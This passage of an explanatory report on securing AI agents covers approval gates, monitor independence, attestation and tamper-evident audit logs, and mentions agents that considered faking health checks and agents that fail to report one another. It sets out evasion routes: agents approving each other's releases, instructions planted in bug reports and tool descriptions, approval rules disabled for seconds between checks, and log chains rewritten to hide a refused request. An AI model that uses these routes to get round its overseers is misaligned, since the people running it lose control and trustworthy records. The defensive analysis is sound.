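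In these percentages, Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, because an agent working alone would grant its own request. A model that followed its instruction and asked for approval therefore counts as having permitted the operation. GPT-6 Astra has a 100% failure rate on this scoring, although 32.7% of all its decisions were requests for confirmation. The 78.1% estimates what would happen if nobody independent answered, and it overstates how often the models ignored their instruction. The same scoring applies to the gate's referrals, so a shop with a person who answers them could do better than the table suggests.

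The study also used different samples, testing the models on 59 disguised operations and 30 normal tasks, and the architecture on 117 and 54. Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8% of the disguised operations. It failed to carry out one of the 30 normal tasks (3.3%), while the architecture wrongly blocked 11.1% of its normal tasks. The difference in security is too large for sampling alone to explain, but the study cannot establish an exact trade-off between security and usefulness.

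Jing, an independent researcher, built the system, wrote the attacks and scored the results alone, on one Windows computer. The paper is a preprint submitted to a journal. Jing finalized the benchmark before running any version of the system on it, which prevents the most obvious kind of tailoring. But each case begins with an action that an agent has already proposed, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a real agent would propose such an action.

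### How much the sandbox contributed

Adding the sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got past everything else. Of the total fall of 90.6 percentage points, about 55 came with the first gate, 13 with the rest of the architecture and 23 with the sandbox. These shares depend on the order in which Jing added the parts. If Jing had added the sandbox first, its share would have included some attacks that the gate also stops.

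The 7.7% is an estimate, because Jing used a model of the sandbox's behaviour for the full benchmark. In a later test on the real sandbox, five of 66 suitable attacks (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, since none of the five attacks that the model predicted would succeed did so. One of the attacks that did succeed deleted a file outside the permitted folder, which the sandbox should have prevented.

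Jing provides firmer evidence by running the same 88 attacks with the sandbox on and off. Forty-five were carried out only when it was off, and none were carried out only when it was on.

Commey's tests make a sandbox look less useful. Of his 74 attacks, 66 succeeded against a list of permitted tools, and a sandbox around the agent's commands reduced this only to 56. His full design let two succeed and held 14 for a reviewer. It confines the agent's own process as well as its commands, and bases each decision on the actual file or program behind the request. Like Jing, Commey tested his own system on his own attacks. The two sets of results are compatible, because many of Commey's attacks did their damage inside the agent's permitted folder or came from the agent's own process, which the simpler sandbox did not confine. A sandbox also doesn't help against a faulty checkout build, which does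 its harm after the executor has released it as approved.

### Agents that approve one another

A maintenance agent that is not allowed to approve its own release could start a helper and ask it to approve the release. The log would show two names, even though the maintenance agent wrote the helper's instructions and chose what information it received. An analysis by the risk company Kovrr, which Jing quotes, attributes the problem to agents "routing through each other", which people cannot do with their own requests.

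Giving each agent its own identity does not fully solve this, so the shop's gate also has to check which agents started the reviewer. Delegated tokens record the chain of agents behind each action, so the gate can reject an approval from any agent that the planner started or that shares a parent with the planner. The reviewer should get its instructions from the shop and its evidence from the repository and the test runner, and the planner should have no way to send it messages.

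Anthropic faced a milder version of this problem in Claude Code, where a separate model checks the agent's actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a helper receives the main agent's instructions where a user's request would normally be, so every task looks to a model checking the helper as if the user had authorised it. Anthropic runs the check when the main agent hands over the task, while it is still clear that the agent chose it, and again when the helper returns its results.

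An approval can also come from the wrong person. Kodathala and colleagues cite a two-week exercise in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner. They argue that an approval counts as independent only if someone who has taken over the agent could not produce it, which rules out approval in the agent's own chat window.

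Agents may also fail to report one another. In the July attack on Hugging Face, investigators found no agent that had alerted a human. Jing's study excludes collusion between agents, so its results cannot show how well the four roles would work if cooperating models filled two of them.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Even an honest second reviewer may add little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each reviewer misses a fraction *p* of bad releases and their mistakes are unrelated, a fraction *p*² gets past both. With *p* = 0.1, that is 1%.

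To allow for related mistakes, let *X*₁ equal 1 when the first reviewer misses a bad release and 0 when it does not, and define *X*₂ in the same way for the second. Each has an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If ρ is the correlation between them, their covariance is ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The chance that both miss is the average of *X*₁*X*₂, which equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance:

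P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.1 the formula gives the following results.

| Correlation ρ | Both reviewers miss | Bad releases that pass, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | about 33 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | about 78 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, adding the second reviewer reduces the share of bad releases that get through from 10% to 5.5%. The second reviewer catches 90% of all bad releases but only 45% of those that the first reviewer missed.

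A reviewer built on the same model as the planner, with the same instructions and evidence, is likely to be towards the bottom of this table. It may make the same mistake about how the tax library works, or be misled by the same planted comment. Multiplying the two miss rates would then overstate the protection several times over. The shop can estimate the true joint miss rate by submitting releases with known faults and counting how often both reviewers miss the same one, which testing each reviewer separately would not reveal.

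Using a different model to approve requests may not be enough, because the evidence the approver sees can matter more than which model it is. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models from nine vendors a request in which the agent's description left out a harmful detail. All 15 approved it. When the models saw a summary that a trusted program had generated from the actual call, all 15 refused. Across all the attacks tested, the trusted summary raised the share the models caught from 30% to 98%. It also led them to refuse 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of an artefact in the test material.

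Anthropic likewise hides the agent's explanations and tool results from the model that reviews actions in Claude Code, which sees the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic reports that the reviewer did worse on a test of judging whether an agent had overstepped when it could also read the explanations and results. An ordinary program differs even more as a reviewer because persuasive wording has no effect on it, though it may miss a disguised command that a model would understand. The errors of a program and a model should be less correlated than those of two models.

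### What human reviewers catch

People make different mistakes from models, but they stop reading prompts when they face a stream of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone does not prove carelessness, because most prompts are probably for safe commands. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

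Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The company has an interest in this result, which it used to justify making the automatic mode the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had little to lose. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the automatic reviewer missed 17%, usually because it treated something the user had said as consent to more than the user meant. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

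The published figures allow a rough check of how much the two reviewers' mistakes overlap. The automatic reviewer missed 116 commands and the testers missed 910. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have missed about 100 of the same commands, but they missed 110. Although this overlap is only slightly larger than chance, the testers caught just six of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer let through. A second reviewer that misses almost everything adds little protection, even if its mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's.

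People also approve actions that they understand but never asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day, which took about 11 minutes on average. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of these. Others first wrote standing rules, choosing "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions they were then asked about. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the second group saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them, but they give no sign that writing rules made people stricter.

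Poor approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of agent misuse, examined 290 public reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not tell them what the command would do, with some reports in both groups. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, because they may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep working.

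Better information helps approvers, although it takes time to read. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless by themselves. In its example, an agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor, but the report contains invoice details that the user said must not leave the company. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions with one of four displays.

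| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The call, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The improvement over a short description is large, but the last display's advantage over the full log is uncertain, because the study was small and exploratory and the margin of error includes zero. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

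The shop therefore has to ration attention. At 33 seconds per prompt, reviewing all 200 daily tasks would take almost two hours a day, while reviewing ten live releases would take less than six minutes. The release prompt could show the changed files, the test results and the effect on customers, all taken from the shop's own systems rather than the agent's description. The gate should also limit how many requests an agent can have open. Kodathala and colleagues found no such limit in any of the seven approval functions where they could test for it.

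People can also review plans instead of single steps. In Claude Code, users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. But an approved plan leaves the details open, so the gate still has to check that each action belongs to the plan, and the executor still needs an approval for the exact build. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) favours a third approach, in which software screens actions by risk and asks people only about the dangerous ones. The paper found no commercial product that used this approach. Anthropic's automatic mode is close, but it mostly blocks a risky action and lets the agent look for another way. It asks the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

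### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

The four roles control what happens after an agent makes a proposal. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, acts earlier by controlling what can influence the proposal. As Jing describes it, one model plans the work and sees only trusted instructions, while a second handles untrusted data. A special interpreter carries out the plan and enforces rules on what each piece of data may be used for. Willison had suggested an informal two-model version in 2023.

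In the shop, the planning model would work from the engineer's request. Its plan might be to look up the bug report, extract the name of the failing page, and run the tests for that page. The second model would read the report and return only the page name. If a customer had planted an instruction in the report to email the payment key, it might mislead the second model, but that model could not add a step to the plan. The interpreter would also block any email whose address came from the report's text, unless the shop's rules allowed it.

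The second model can still return the wrong page name, and the planner can still write a bad repair. Planning in advance is also difficult when the next step depends on what the agent finds. A programmer repairing the checkout has to read the code before deciding what to change, and the shop may not be able to trust all of that code. Separating plans from data therefore suits jobs with predictable steps better than open-ended repairs. It doesn't replace independent approval, since the interpreter wouldn't catch an error in the trusted plan.

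Designs of this kind have had little influence on the commercial agents that researchers have examined. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared proposals in the literature with five such agents and found that the agents largely lacked formally grounded rules enforced by ordinary code. Instead, they repeatedly asked the user for permission or had a model review actions automatically, often with little user control over the model's decisions. The comparison covers permission systems in general, so it does not show whether any company uses CaMeL.

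## Independent monitoring of the controls themselves

Separating the planner, gate, executor and auditor protects the shop only while each part stays as approved. If someone deletes the rule that reserves live releases for a person, the gate will approve whatever the agent proposes, and the records will look correct. Integrity monitoring looks for such changes by comparing the controls with an approved reference, whereas behaviour monitoring tracks what the agent does.

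### Why the shop needs both kinds

One Friday evening, an engineer switches off the approval rule to get an urgent fix out and forgets to switch it on again. The maintenance agent spends the weekend running tests. Behaviour monitoring raises no alarm because the agent has done nothing wrong, but anyone who plants an instruction in a bug report might now get code onto the live site without a colleague's approval. Comparing the gate's rules with the approved copy would have shown on Friday night that the rule was off.

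If a customer-service agent cancels the wrong customer's order while every setting matches its approved copy, the integrity check still passes because no control has changed. Only a monitor that checks the cancellation and who requested it might detect the mistake.

A file either matches its reference or it doesn't, so the shop can let software stop the agent automatically after a mismatch. False alarms come mostly from legitimate changes that nobody entered in the reference, so they become rarer with better record-keeping. Deciding whether a series of actions is improper takes judgement, and a behaviour monitor will sometimes be wrong however carefully the shop runs it.

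### What has to match the approved copy

An attacker, a careless administrator or the agent itself could weaken the shop's controls in several places.

| What to check | A harmful change at the shop |
|---|---|
| Policy files | The gate no longer refers live releases to a person |
| Permissions | The agent's account gains the right to approve change requests |
| Sandbox settings | A test environment described as offline gets a route to the internet |
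| Tool definitions | The description of the test runner now includes an instruction to send it the payment key |
| Standing instructions | The sentence that limits the agent's task disappears |
| Agent memory | A false note states that the engineer has approved all releases in advance |
| The monitors | Someone raises the threshold for an alarm |

Rashidi reviews 39 papers on agent security and identifies four recurring causes of failure, one of which is that a system checks authorisation once and does not check it again. Permissions remain after the subtask that needed them has ended, files change after the agent has read them, and tool definitions change after a client program has accepted them. In one of the studies reviewed, 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol showed tool poisoning, where a tool's own description contains malicious instructions. In another,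 most of the seven well-known client programs tested did not validate tool descriptions at all.

The check also has to come early enough. Older versions of Claude Code could run code from an untrusted project before the user had said whether they trusted the project, a flaw Anthropic has since fixed.

Standing instructions belong on the list even though they are a weak control. In tests that Rashidi describes, removing the sentence stating the authorised scope raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. Memory is the hardest item to monitor because an agent's notes are supposed to change. The shop can't compare them with a fixed copy, so it has to check which program wrote each entry and whether anyone has removed or restored one.

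### Hashes, signatures, heartbeats and test cases

The simplest check uses digests, like those the executor computes for builds. When the shop approves a version of the gate's rules, it stores their digest where neither the agent nor the gate can write. A checker later recomputes the digest from the rules in use and compares the two. A difference shows that something has changed but not whether the change was harmful, so the shop must store a new digest with every legitimate update.

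With signed configuration, the gate itself checks its rules. The person responsible signs each new set of rules with a private key, and the gate loads only rules with a valid signature. This can prevent a bad change instead of reporting it afterwards. However, an attacker could restore old rules, because their signatures are still valid, so the rules also need a version number that the gate never allows to decrease. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to memory. Its system, Omega, gives each entry in an agent's long-term memory a counter that can only increase, which exposes any attempt to restore an old version.

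A checker that has crashed raises no alarms, so the shop can't assume that no alarms means no problems. It can instead require a heartbeat, a regular signal from a control, and let the agent act only while the signal continues. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) calls its version "no kernel, no agent". The agent doesn't start if it can't reach the service that authorises its actions, and it stops taking consequential actions if the service stays unreachable for longer than a set tolerance. If that service works 99.9% of the time, the shop's agents could be stopped for almost nine hours a year.

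The signal has to be hard to imitate, because in July OpenAI's agents considered faking the health checks that the infrastructure ran on them. A checker can send a new random number each time and accept only a reply that the control has signed with a key the agent cannot access.

A control may not do what its owners think, even if its digest matches and its heartbeat is steady. In Dobrin and Chmiel's system, an empty list of patterns for a path permits everything on that path, so a file can be valid and offer no protection. They also found that reviewing changes was not enough when they rewrote their service in another programming language. The first time they replayed all their test cases against the live service, they found nine differences from the original that sampled tests had missed. The shop could run a similar check every morning by proposing a release it knows is forbidden and confirming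 that the gate refuses it.

### Asking the hardware

An attacker who has taken over the gate's machine can make it report the approved digest while it runs something else. Remote attestation gets the answer from the hardware instead:

1. As the machine starts, it computes a digest of each piece of software before running it and stores the digests in protected hardware.
2. A verifier on another computer sends a fresh random number.
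3. The hardware signs the digests and the number with a key that ordinary software cannot read.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, the number against the one it sent, and the digests against a list of approved versions.

*AI Identity* (2026), in its review of standards for agents, describes two kinds of hardware that can monitor the controls independently. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that can prove an agent is running specific, unmodified code. A Trusted Platform Module is dedicated security hardware that records how the host computer started and how it is configured.

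If all the checks pass, the verifier has evidence that the remote machine launched the approved software on genuine hardware. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of that evidence depends on how well the manufacturer built the protected area, whether the list of approved versions is up to date, and how far one trusts the manufacturer's attestation service. The verifier learns little from it about what happens after the launch, when somebody could exploit a flaw in the approved software.

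Some designs tie the evidence more closely to the agent's actions. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) wraps an agent in a publicly known safety filter and produces a new attestation for every response, so a user can verify that the filter ran on the input before the answer came back. The attestation doesn't show that the filter judged correctly. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) attests whether the observed actions of an agent on a supercomputer satisfied constraints derived from its authorised job. This attestation combines both kinds of monitoring, but it is only as reliable as those constraints.

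### Degrees of independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that organisations should grade an auditor's independence instead of just declaring it. The same applies to a monitor, because its location determines which failures it survives.

| Where the monitor runs | What it survives | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Same process as the agent's harness | Honest mistakes by the agent | Any code that runs in that process |
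| Same machine, separate process and account | An agent that controls its own process | Administrator rights, or a flaw in the operating system's core |
| Separate virtual machine | An agent that controls its whole operating system | A flaw in the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart |
| Separate hardware | Flaws in the hypervisor and in the agent's operating system | Administrators who control both machines |
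| Separate organisation | Dishonest or compromised administrators at the shop | False or incomplete evidence from the shop |

Dobrin and Chmiel explain that a monitor in the same process as the agent offers little protection because code there can replace a safety check with another function while the program runs, or skip the call to it. Many agents have no more separation than the second row of the table describes. In *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), a survey of agent software, 45% of the projects isolated execution in separate processes and 31% in containers. A monitor on the same host as the agent can be no better separated from it than these methods allow.

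Security researchers built monitors for the lower rows long before AI agents existed. *Sprobes* (2014) describes two of them. Livewire ran in the hypervisor, while Copilot (unrelated to today's coding assistant) ran on a separate processor, checked memory at intervals and reported to a remote administration station. Separate hardware helps because a flaw in the hypervisor or the operating system's core can undo any protection built in software, as *Neverland* (2019) points out. But a monitor on separate hardware can read only raw memory, which is hard to interpret without further information.

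A separate organisation is not always the safest choice. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* notes that an outside auditor's agent may run on the audited company's infrastructure, use its credentials, or read tool outputs that can steer the agent. The evidence also usually comes from the audited system. If an auditor installs a checker on the shop's own server, the auditor is legally separate, but the checker technically belongs in the second row. The shop therefore has to ask who controls a monitor, where it runs and where its evidence comes from, and judge its independence by the weakest of the three answers.

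A small checker with read-only access, running in a separate cloud account, is probably enough to monitor the gate's rules. It keeps working even if an attacker takes over both the agent's machine and the gate, and an attacker who takes over the checker gains no power to change anything.

### Changes that last only seconds

A checker that runs at intervals can miss a change that someone quickly undoes. Let the checks take place every *T* seconds, and let the change begin at a random moment and last *d* seconds. The wait until the next check is then equally likely to be any length between 0 and *T*. The check catches the change only if the wait is shorter than *d*, so

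P(caught) = *d*/*T* when *d* is below *T*, and 1 otherwise.

If the agent switches off the approval rule, releases a build and restores the rule within 20 seconds, a check that runs every 300 seconds has about a 7% chance (20/300) of detecting the change.

| Time between checks | Checks per day | Chance of catching a 20-second change |
|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds | 288 | 6.7% |
| 60 seconds | 1,440 | 33.3% |
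| 20 seconds | 4,320 | 100% |

Assuming a random start overstates the chance of detection if the agent knows the schedule. It can then begin right after a check, which reduces the chance to zero in the first two rows. If checks instead come at random with an average gap of 300 seconds, the chance is 1 − *e*^(−20/300), or 6.4%, whenever the agent starts. Lasting changes are much easier to find. A daily check would have run several times while the unauthorised account existed in OpenAI's package store.

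Researchers protecting operating systems had the same problem. Copilot and similar monitors took periodic snapshots of memory, and *Co-processor-based Behavior Monitoring* (2018) notes that an attacker can evade them by erasing the traces before each snapshot. An event-driven monitor runs whenever a protected item changes, so the chance of detection no longer depends on how long the change lasts. *Kernel-level Rootkit Detection, Prevention and Behavior Profiling* (2023) reports that monitors that watch memory writes catch such brief attacks, but that the event-triggered kind requires extra hardware.

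The shop doesn't need special hardware if the service that stores its settings can send a message whenever one changes. But messages can get lost, and someone with enough rights can turn them off, so a slow periodic comparison is still worth running as a backup.

The shop can also check the rules at the moment of use, which Rashidi proposes as a remedy for stale checks. The executor would compare the gate's rules with the approved digest before each release, so any release during the 20 seconds would fail. Each approval should also contain the digest of the rules the gate used to issue it. Otherwise the agent could obtain an approval during the 20 seconds, restore the rules, and use the approval afterwards.

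### Omega: attestation for agents in the cloud

Bodea and colleagues designed Omega for customers who run agents on a cloud whose operator they don't trust. Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine, where the hardware protects memory from the cloud operator. The virtual machine has three privilege levels. A small trusted monitor has the highest, the platform and the policy engine have the middle, and the agents and language models have the lowest. Software at a lower level should be unable to change anything above it.

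Attesting all of this for every action would be slow, so Omega measures the rarely changing parts once and reuses the results. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation and report the following times.

| What Omega attests | Time |
|---|---|
| The platform | 8.3 seconds |
| The language model | 15.6 seconds |
| The agent | 1.6 seconds |
| The input and output of a request | About 0.2 seconds |

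Repeating everything for each of the shop's 200 daily tasks would take about 86 minutes a day. Attesting the first three parts once a day and only the inputs and outputs for each task would take just over a minute. A policy check adds 39.8 milliseconds, or less than 2.5%, to a model request of about 1.67 seconds.

Without policies, between 90% and 100% of the attacks in five test scenarios succeeded, and with policies none did. In one scenario, where a planted instruction inflates a payment, stopping the attack depends on a person refusing to confirm the transfer. Planted instructions also reduced the share of requests for which one model made the correct tool call from 99% to 71.2%. The share rose to 81% when the policies were active and their refusals prompted the model to try again.

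These results do not test the central security claim. The prototype has no separation into privilege levels, and Bodea and colleagues evaluated it without the measured start-up on which the attestation depends. They estimate from a small separate measurement that the levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time, but this does not show whether an agent could reach the policy engine. Their machine-checked proof covers the attestation protocol and assumes that the hardware's own attestation works.

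Omega also assumes that a component, once validated, continues to behave as measured. It doesn't cover later compromise, such as a 20-second change to a running component, nor does it cover physical attacks, denial of service or side channels (leaks through things like timing). Because the policy engine and the logger share the middle level, one flaw there could affect both.

### The Unfireable Safety Kernel: no kernel, no agent

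Dobrin and Chmiel, of ARYA Labs, trust the operator's host but not the agent. Their kernel is a separate process that must authorise every consequential action. Requests pass through four checkpoints on the way, in the web server, the application, the individual tool call and the client library, and each can refuse them. The build fails if any checkpoint is missing. The kernel has no function for adding new kinds of request while it runs, so an agent can't expand the kernel's role.

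A background program called the reconciler monitors integrity. It looks for permitted actions that bypassed a checkpoint, and it compares the running kernel's digest with the one in a release list signed by the operator. If it checks at intervals of *T*, it has only a *d*/*T* chance of catching a kernel substitution that lasts a shorter time *d*, as with any other short change.

With 20 requests at a time, 99% finished within 496.9 milliseconds. That is long for a check on every action, and performance got worse at 100 requests. But on the company's production server, the kernel met a 10-millisecond limit on the same measure, so the overhead evidently depends heavily on load and equipment. In the main security test, a program built to escape made 1,000 attempts to modify the system it ran in. The kernel blocked all 704 changes to the safety-critical core and allowed the other 296, which were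 harmless. With the kill switch on, it blocked all 300 further attempts.

The test produced 704 refusals and no failures, which by the rule of thumb for such results puts the failure rate below about 0.4%, but only for attacks like those in the test. Dobrin and Chmiel devised the attacks themselves and had not yet commissioned an outside team. They also didn't confirm that the changes the kernel authorised persisted. The system under test was a deterministic, self-improving program rather than a language model with tools.

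The formal proof on the running code is narrower than its prominence in the paper suggests. It covers the function that decides whether the client may contact the kernel after a fault, which has only twelve possible combinations of inputs. The code that verifies signatures and evaluates policies has tests but no proof. The security test excluded adversaries who could read the operator's signing key or write to the environment of the helper program that holds the policies. On a real server, an integrity monitor would have to establish that adversaries still cannot do either.

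### Watching sequences of actions

Even when every control is intact, an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. One way to catch this is to specify the order in which steps must occur. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the bank Barclays, turns each such rule into a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a few defined states. When an agent makes a bank transfer, the machine moves from "idle" to "pending approval". If a manager approves the transfer within 60 seconds, the machine moves to "accepted". Otherwise, it reports a violation. Unless other software holds the transfer in the meantime, this report may come a minute after the money has left.

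The rules depend on events arriving in order. Wang and colleagues state that late events can cause missed violations but never false alarms. Their example seems to contradict this, since if the manager approved in time but the approval reached the monitor after 60 seconds, it would look like a missing approval. They tested the framework on 1,000 synthetic scenarios, so its performance on real delays is unknown.

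Other monitors use earlier runs to establish what normal work looks like. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) records where each value in a tool call came from, such as the user's request, a trusted source or a stranger's email. Each proposed action goes through up to three layers. The first compares the pattern of steps and sources with earlier runs, and allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. For ambiguous actions, the second checks sensitive values, such as account numbers, against a list of known ones. The third uses a language model to judge any actions that are still unresolved.

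The abstract reports that this stopped 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of benign runs. For these figures, the researchers fitted the rules to every run in the benchmark and then tested them on the same runs. They justify this by the comparison with Progent and CaMeL, whose policies also cover the whole benchmark. But a company has to deal with tasks that its monitor has never seen, and the other settings are more informative about those.

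| Setting | Injections blocked | Benign runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, tested on the runs used for fitting | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Rules, tested on runs left out of the fitting | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Rules, fitted on a different set of runs | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| Learned classifier, tested on runs left out | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| Progent | 88.4% | 93.7% |
| CaMeL | 99.3% | 31.0% |

On unfamiliar runs, the monitor stops almost as many unauthorised attempts but blocks considerably more legitimate work. If it blocked 12.9% of the shop's benign tasks, as in the second row, it would interrupt about 26 a day, or more than 9,000 a year, to stop most of seven unauthorised attempts. The benchmark probably exaggerates the problem, because its users let the agent take details such as the recipient of a payment from a file. On a larger set of runs that Sequeira and Iqbal created with more specific requests,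 the learned classifier allowed 96.4% of benign runs and blocked 96.8% of unauthorised ones. At that rate, the shop would still have over 2,600 false alarms a year.

In Agent-Sentry, the model that drives the agent also reports where each value came from, and a planted instruction may influence what it reports. This weakness in the evidence matters more than the percentages. Sequeira and Iqbal check some of these reports against the original text, for example by searching earlier emails for a value that supposedly came from the user. They acknowledge that this reduces the dependence on the model's reports but doesn't remove it. A separate program that tracks values as they pass through the harness would provide better evidence, and they name a separate tracking mechanism as future work.

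### When the monitor is a language model

A model can judge cases that no fixed rule covers. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the file contains a new account number, a model can judge whether the number belongs to the bill or to an attacker. Agent-Sentry's judge looks for instructions in text that should only describe something, but it can't reliably recognise a forged invoice that looks real.

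The judge reads text that the agent wrote or selected, which can sway it. It should therefore get the actual tool call without the agent's explanations, as should a model that approves requests. Some untrusted text will remain, since the judge can't assess the account number without seeing the file. Sequeira and Iqbal limit this text to short, marked excerpts and say that a model is brittle as the sole defence against injections.

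They also use the judge only as a fallback behind the learned classifier. Only 3.1% of decisions on their larger set of runs reached the judge, which cut the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.073. The shop could go further and allow a model to block or refer an action, but never to permit one that the gate has refused. A mistaken judge would then cause delays, but it couldn't widen the agent's authority.

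Small changes to such a monitor can greatly affect its accuracy. Used alone with a carefully tuned prompt, the judge blocked 95.4% of attacks and allowed 98.0% of benign runs. With a plain prompt, the same model blocked only 75.5% of attacks and allowed 82.0% of benign runs. The judge's prompt and settings therefore need an approved digest, just as the gate's rules do. If the shop rents the model from a provider, it also needs to know that the provider hasn't replaced the model, which a digest of the prompt can't show. *AI Identity* mentions SVIP, a technique for proving which model produced a given output. Without such a technique, the shop can still send the judge a fixed set of known cases every day and investigate if the answers change.

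## Audit records the agent cannot change

If the integrity checker finds on Monday that the approval rule was off all weekend, the shop needs a record of what its agents did in the meantime. That record is of little use if the agents could have edited it, so isolated audit keeps it where they can't change it. The recorder needs the same protection, because an agent that can switch it off can act without leaving a record.

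### Transcripts, traces and explanations

Most agent systems already keep a transcript, but it may leave things out. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the records of several harnesses with an outside copy of the traffic between harness and model. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call per turn. When the model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records had gaps for this or a similar reason, though all 19 looked complete.

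Developers also collect traces to find out where a run failed. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, point out that tracing tools assume a single party who produces the data, reads it and can change it later. That assumption is fine for debugging, but it makes the traces no help in a dispute where the operator, or an agent with the operator's rights, may have a reason to alter them.

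The evidence that an agent took an action should not depend on its explanation of why it acted, because that explanation is not a record of what it did. Bindschaedler and colleagues store the model's proposed action in their recorder and leave out its reasoning. Reasoning varies between providers and model versions, it raises privacy concerns, and some providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it. It can still help behaviour monitoring, as OpenAI's new monitoring of its agents' written reasoning suggests.

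### Four properties of a usable record

If the shop later has to establish how build 412 reached the live site, its record needs four properties.

| Property | Question | How the shop's log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Is every action there? | A release takes a route that the recorder does not cover |
| Integrity | Are the entries still as the recorder wrote them? | Someone changes "refused" to "approved" |
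| Attribution | Who acted, for whom, and who wrote the entry? | Several agents share one account |
| Order | What came before what? | An approval given after the release appears before it |

Attribution requires the most detail. Each entry in Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder consists of the proposed action, the policy decision, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the software versions in use, and the agent that delegated the task. They explicitly do not aim for completeness. The recorder protects the events that reach it but cannot ensure that all of them do.

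### A hash chain on four entries

To protect integrity and order, a recorder can store a digest with each entry that covers both the entry and the digest before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ∥ entry i)

H is the function that computes digests, ∥ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Real digests are too long to compute by hand, so the example below uses a toy function with a starting value of 0. Each entry has a number, and its digest is the last two digits of 7 times the previous digest plus that number.

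| Entry | Number | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads the bug report | 25 | 7 × 0 + 25 = 25 | 25 |
| 2. Agent runs the checkout tests | 40 | 7 × 25 + 40 = 215 | 15 |
| 3. Agent asks for the payment key and the gate refuses | 61 | 7 × 15 + 61 = 166 | 66 |
| 4. Agent proposes build 412 for release | 12 | 7 × 66 + 12 = 474 | 74 |

Suppose the agent wants to hide its request for the payment key. If it can change entries but leaves the stored digests alone, a checker that recalculates the chain will notice:

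- If the agent rewrites entry 3 so that its number becomes 33, the checker gets 38 where the log has 66.
- If it deletes entry 3, the checker gets 17 for the entry that follows, where the log has 74.
- If it swaps entries 2 and 3, the checker gets 36 for the entry now in second place, where the log has 66.

The toy function is easy to cheat because many entries produce the same two digits. With a modern digest function, nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same digest.

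The chain doesn't protect the log if the agent can rewrite the whole file. The agent can delete entry 3 and recalculate the digests after it, leaving the digests 25, 15 and 17, which pass every check. Deleting entries from the end, such as 3 and 4, is even easier because the remaining digests, 25 and 15, are already correct.

A secret key prevents the recalculation, because only someone with the key can compute a valid digest. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a keyed chain exposed all 500 attempts at tampering, which included edited, deleted and reordered entries as well as forged digests. The attacker didn't have the key, and none of the attempts cut off the end of the log.

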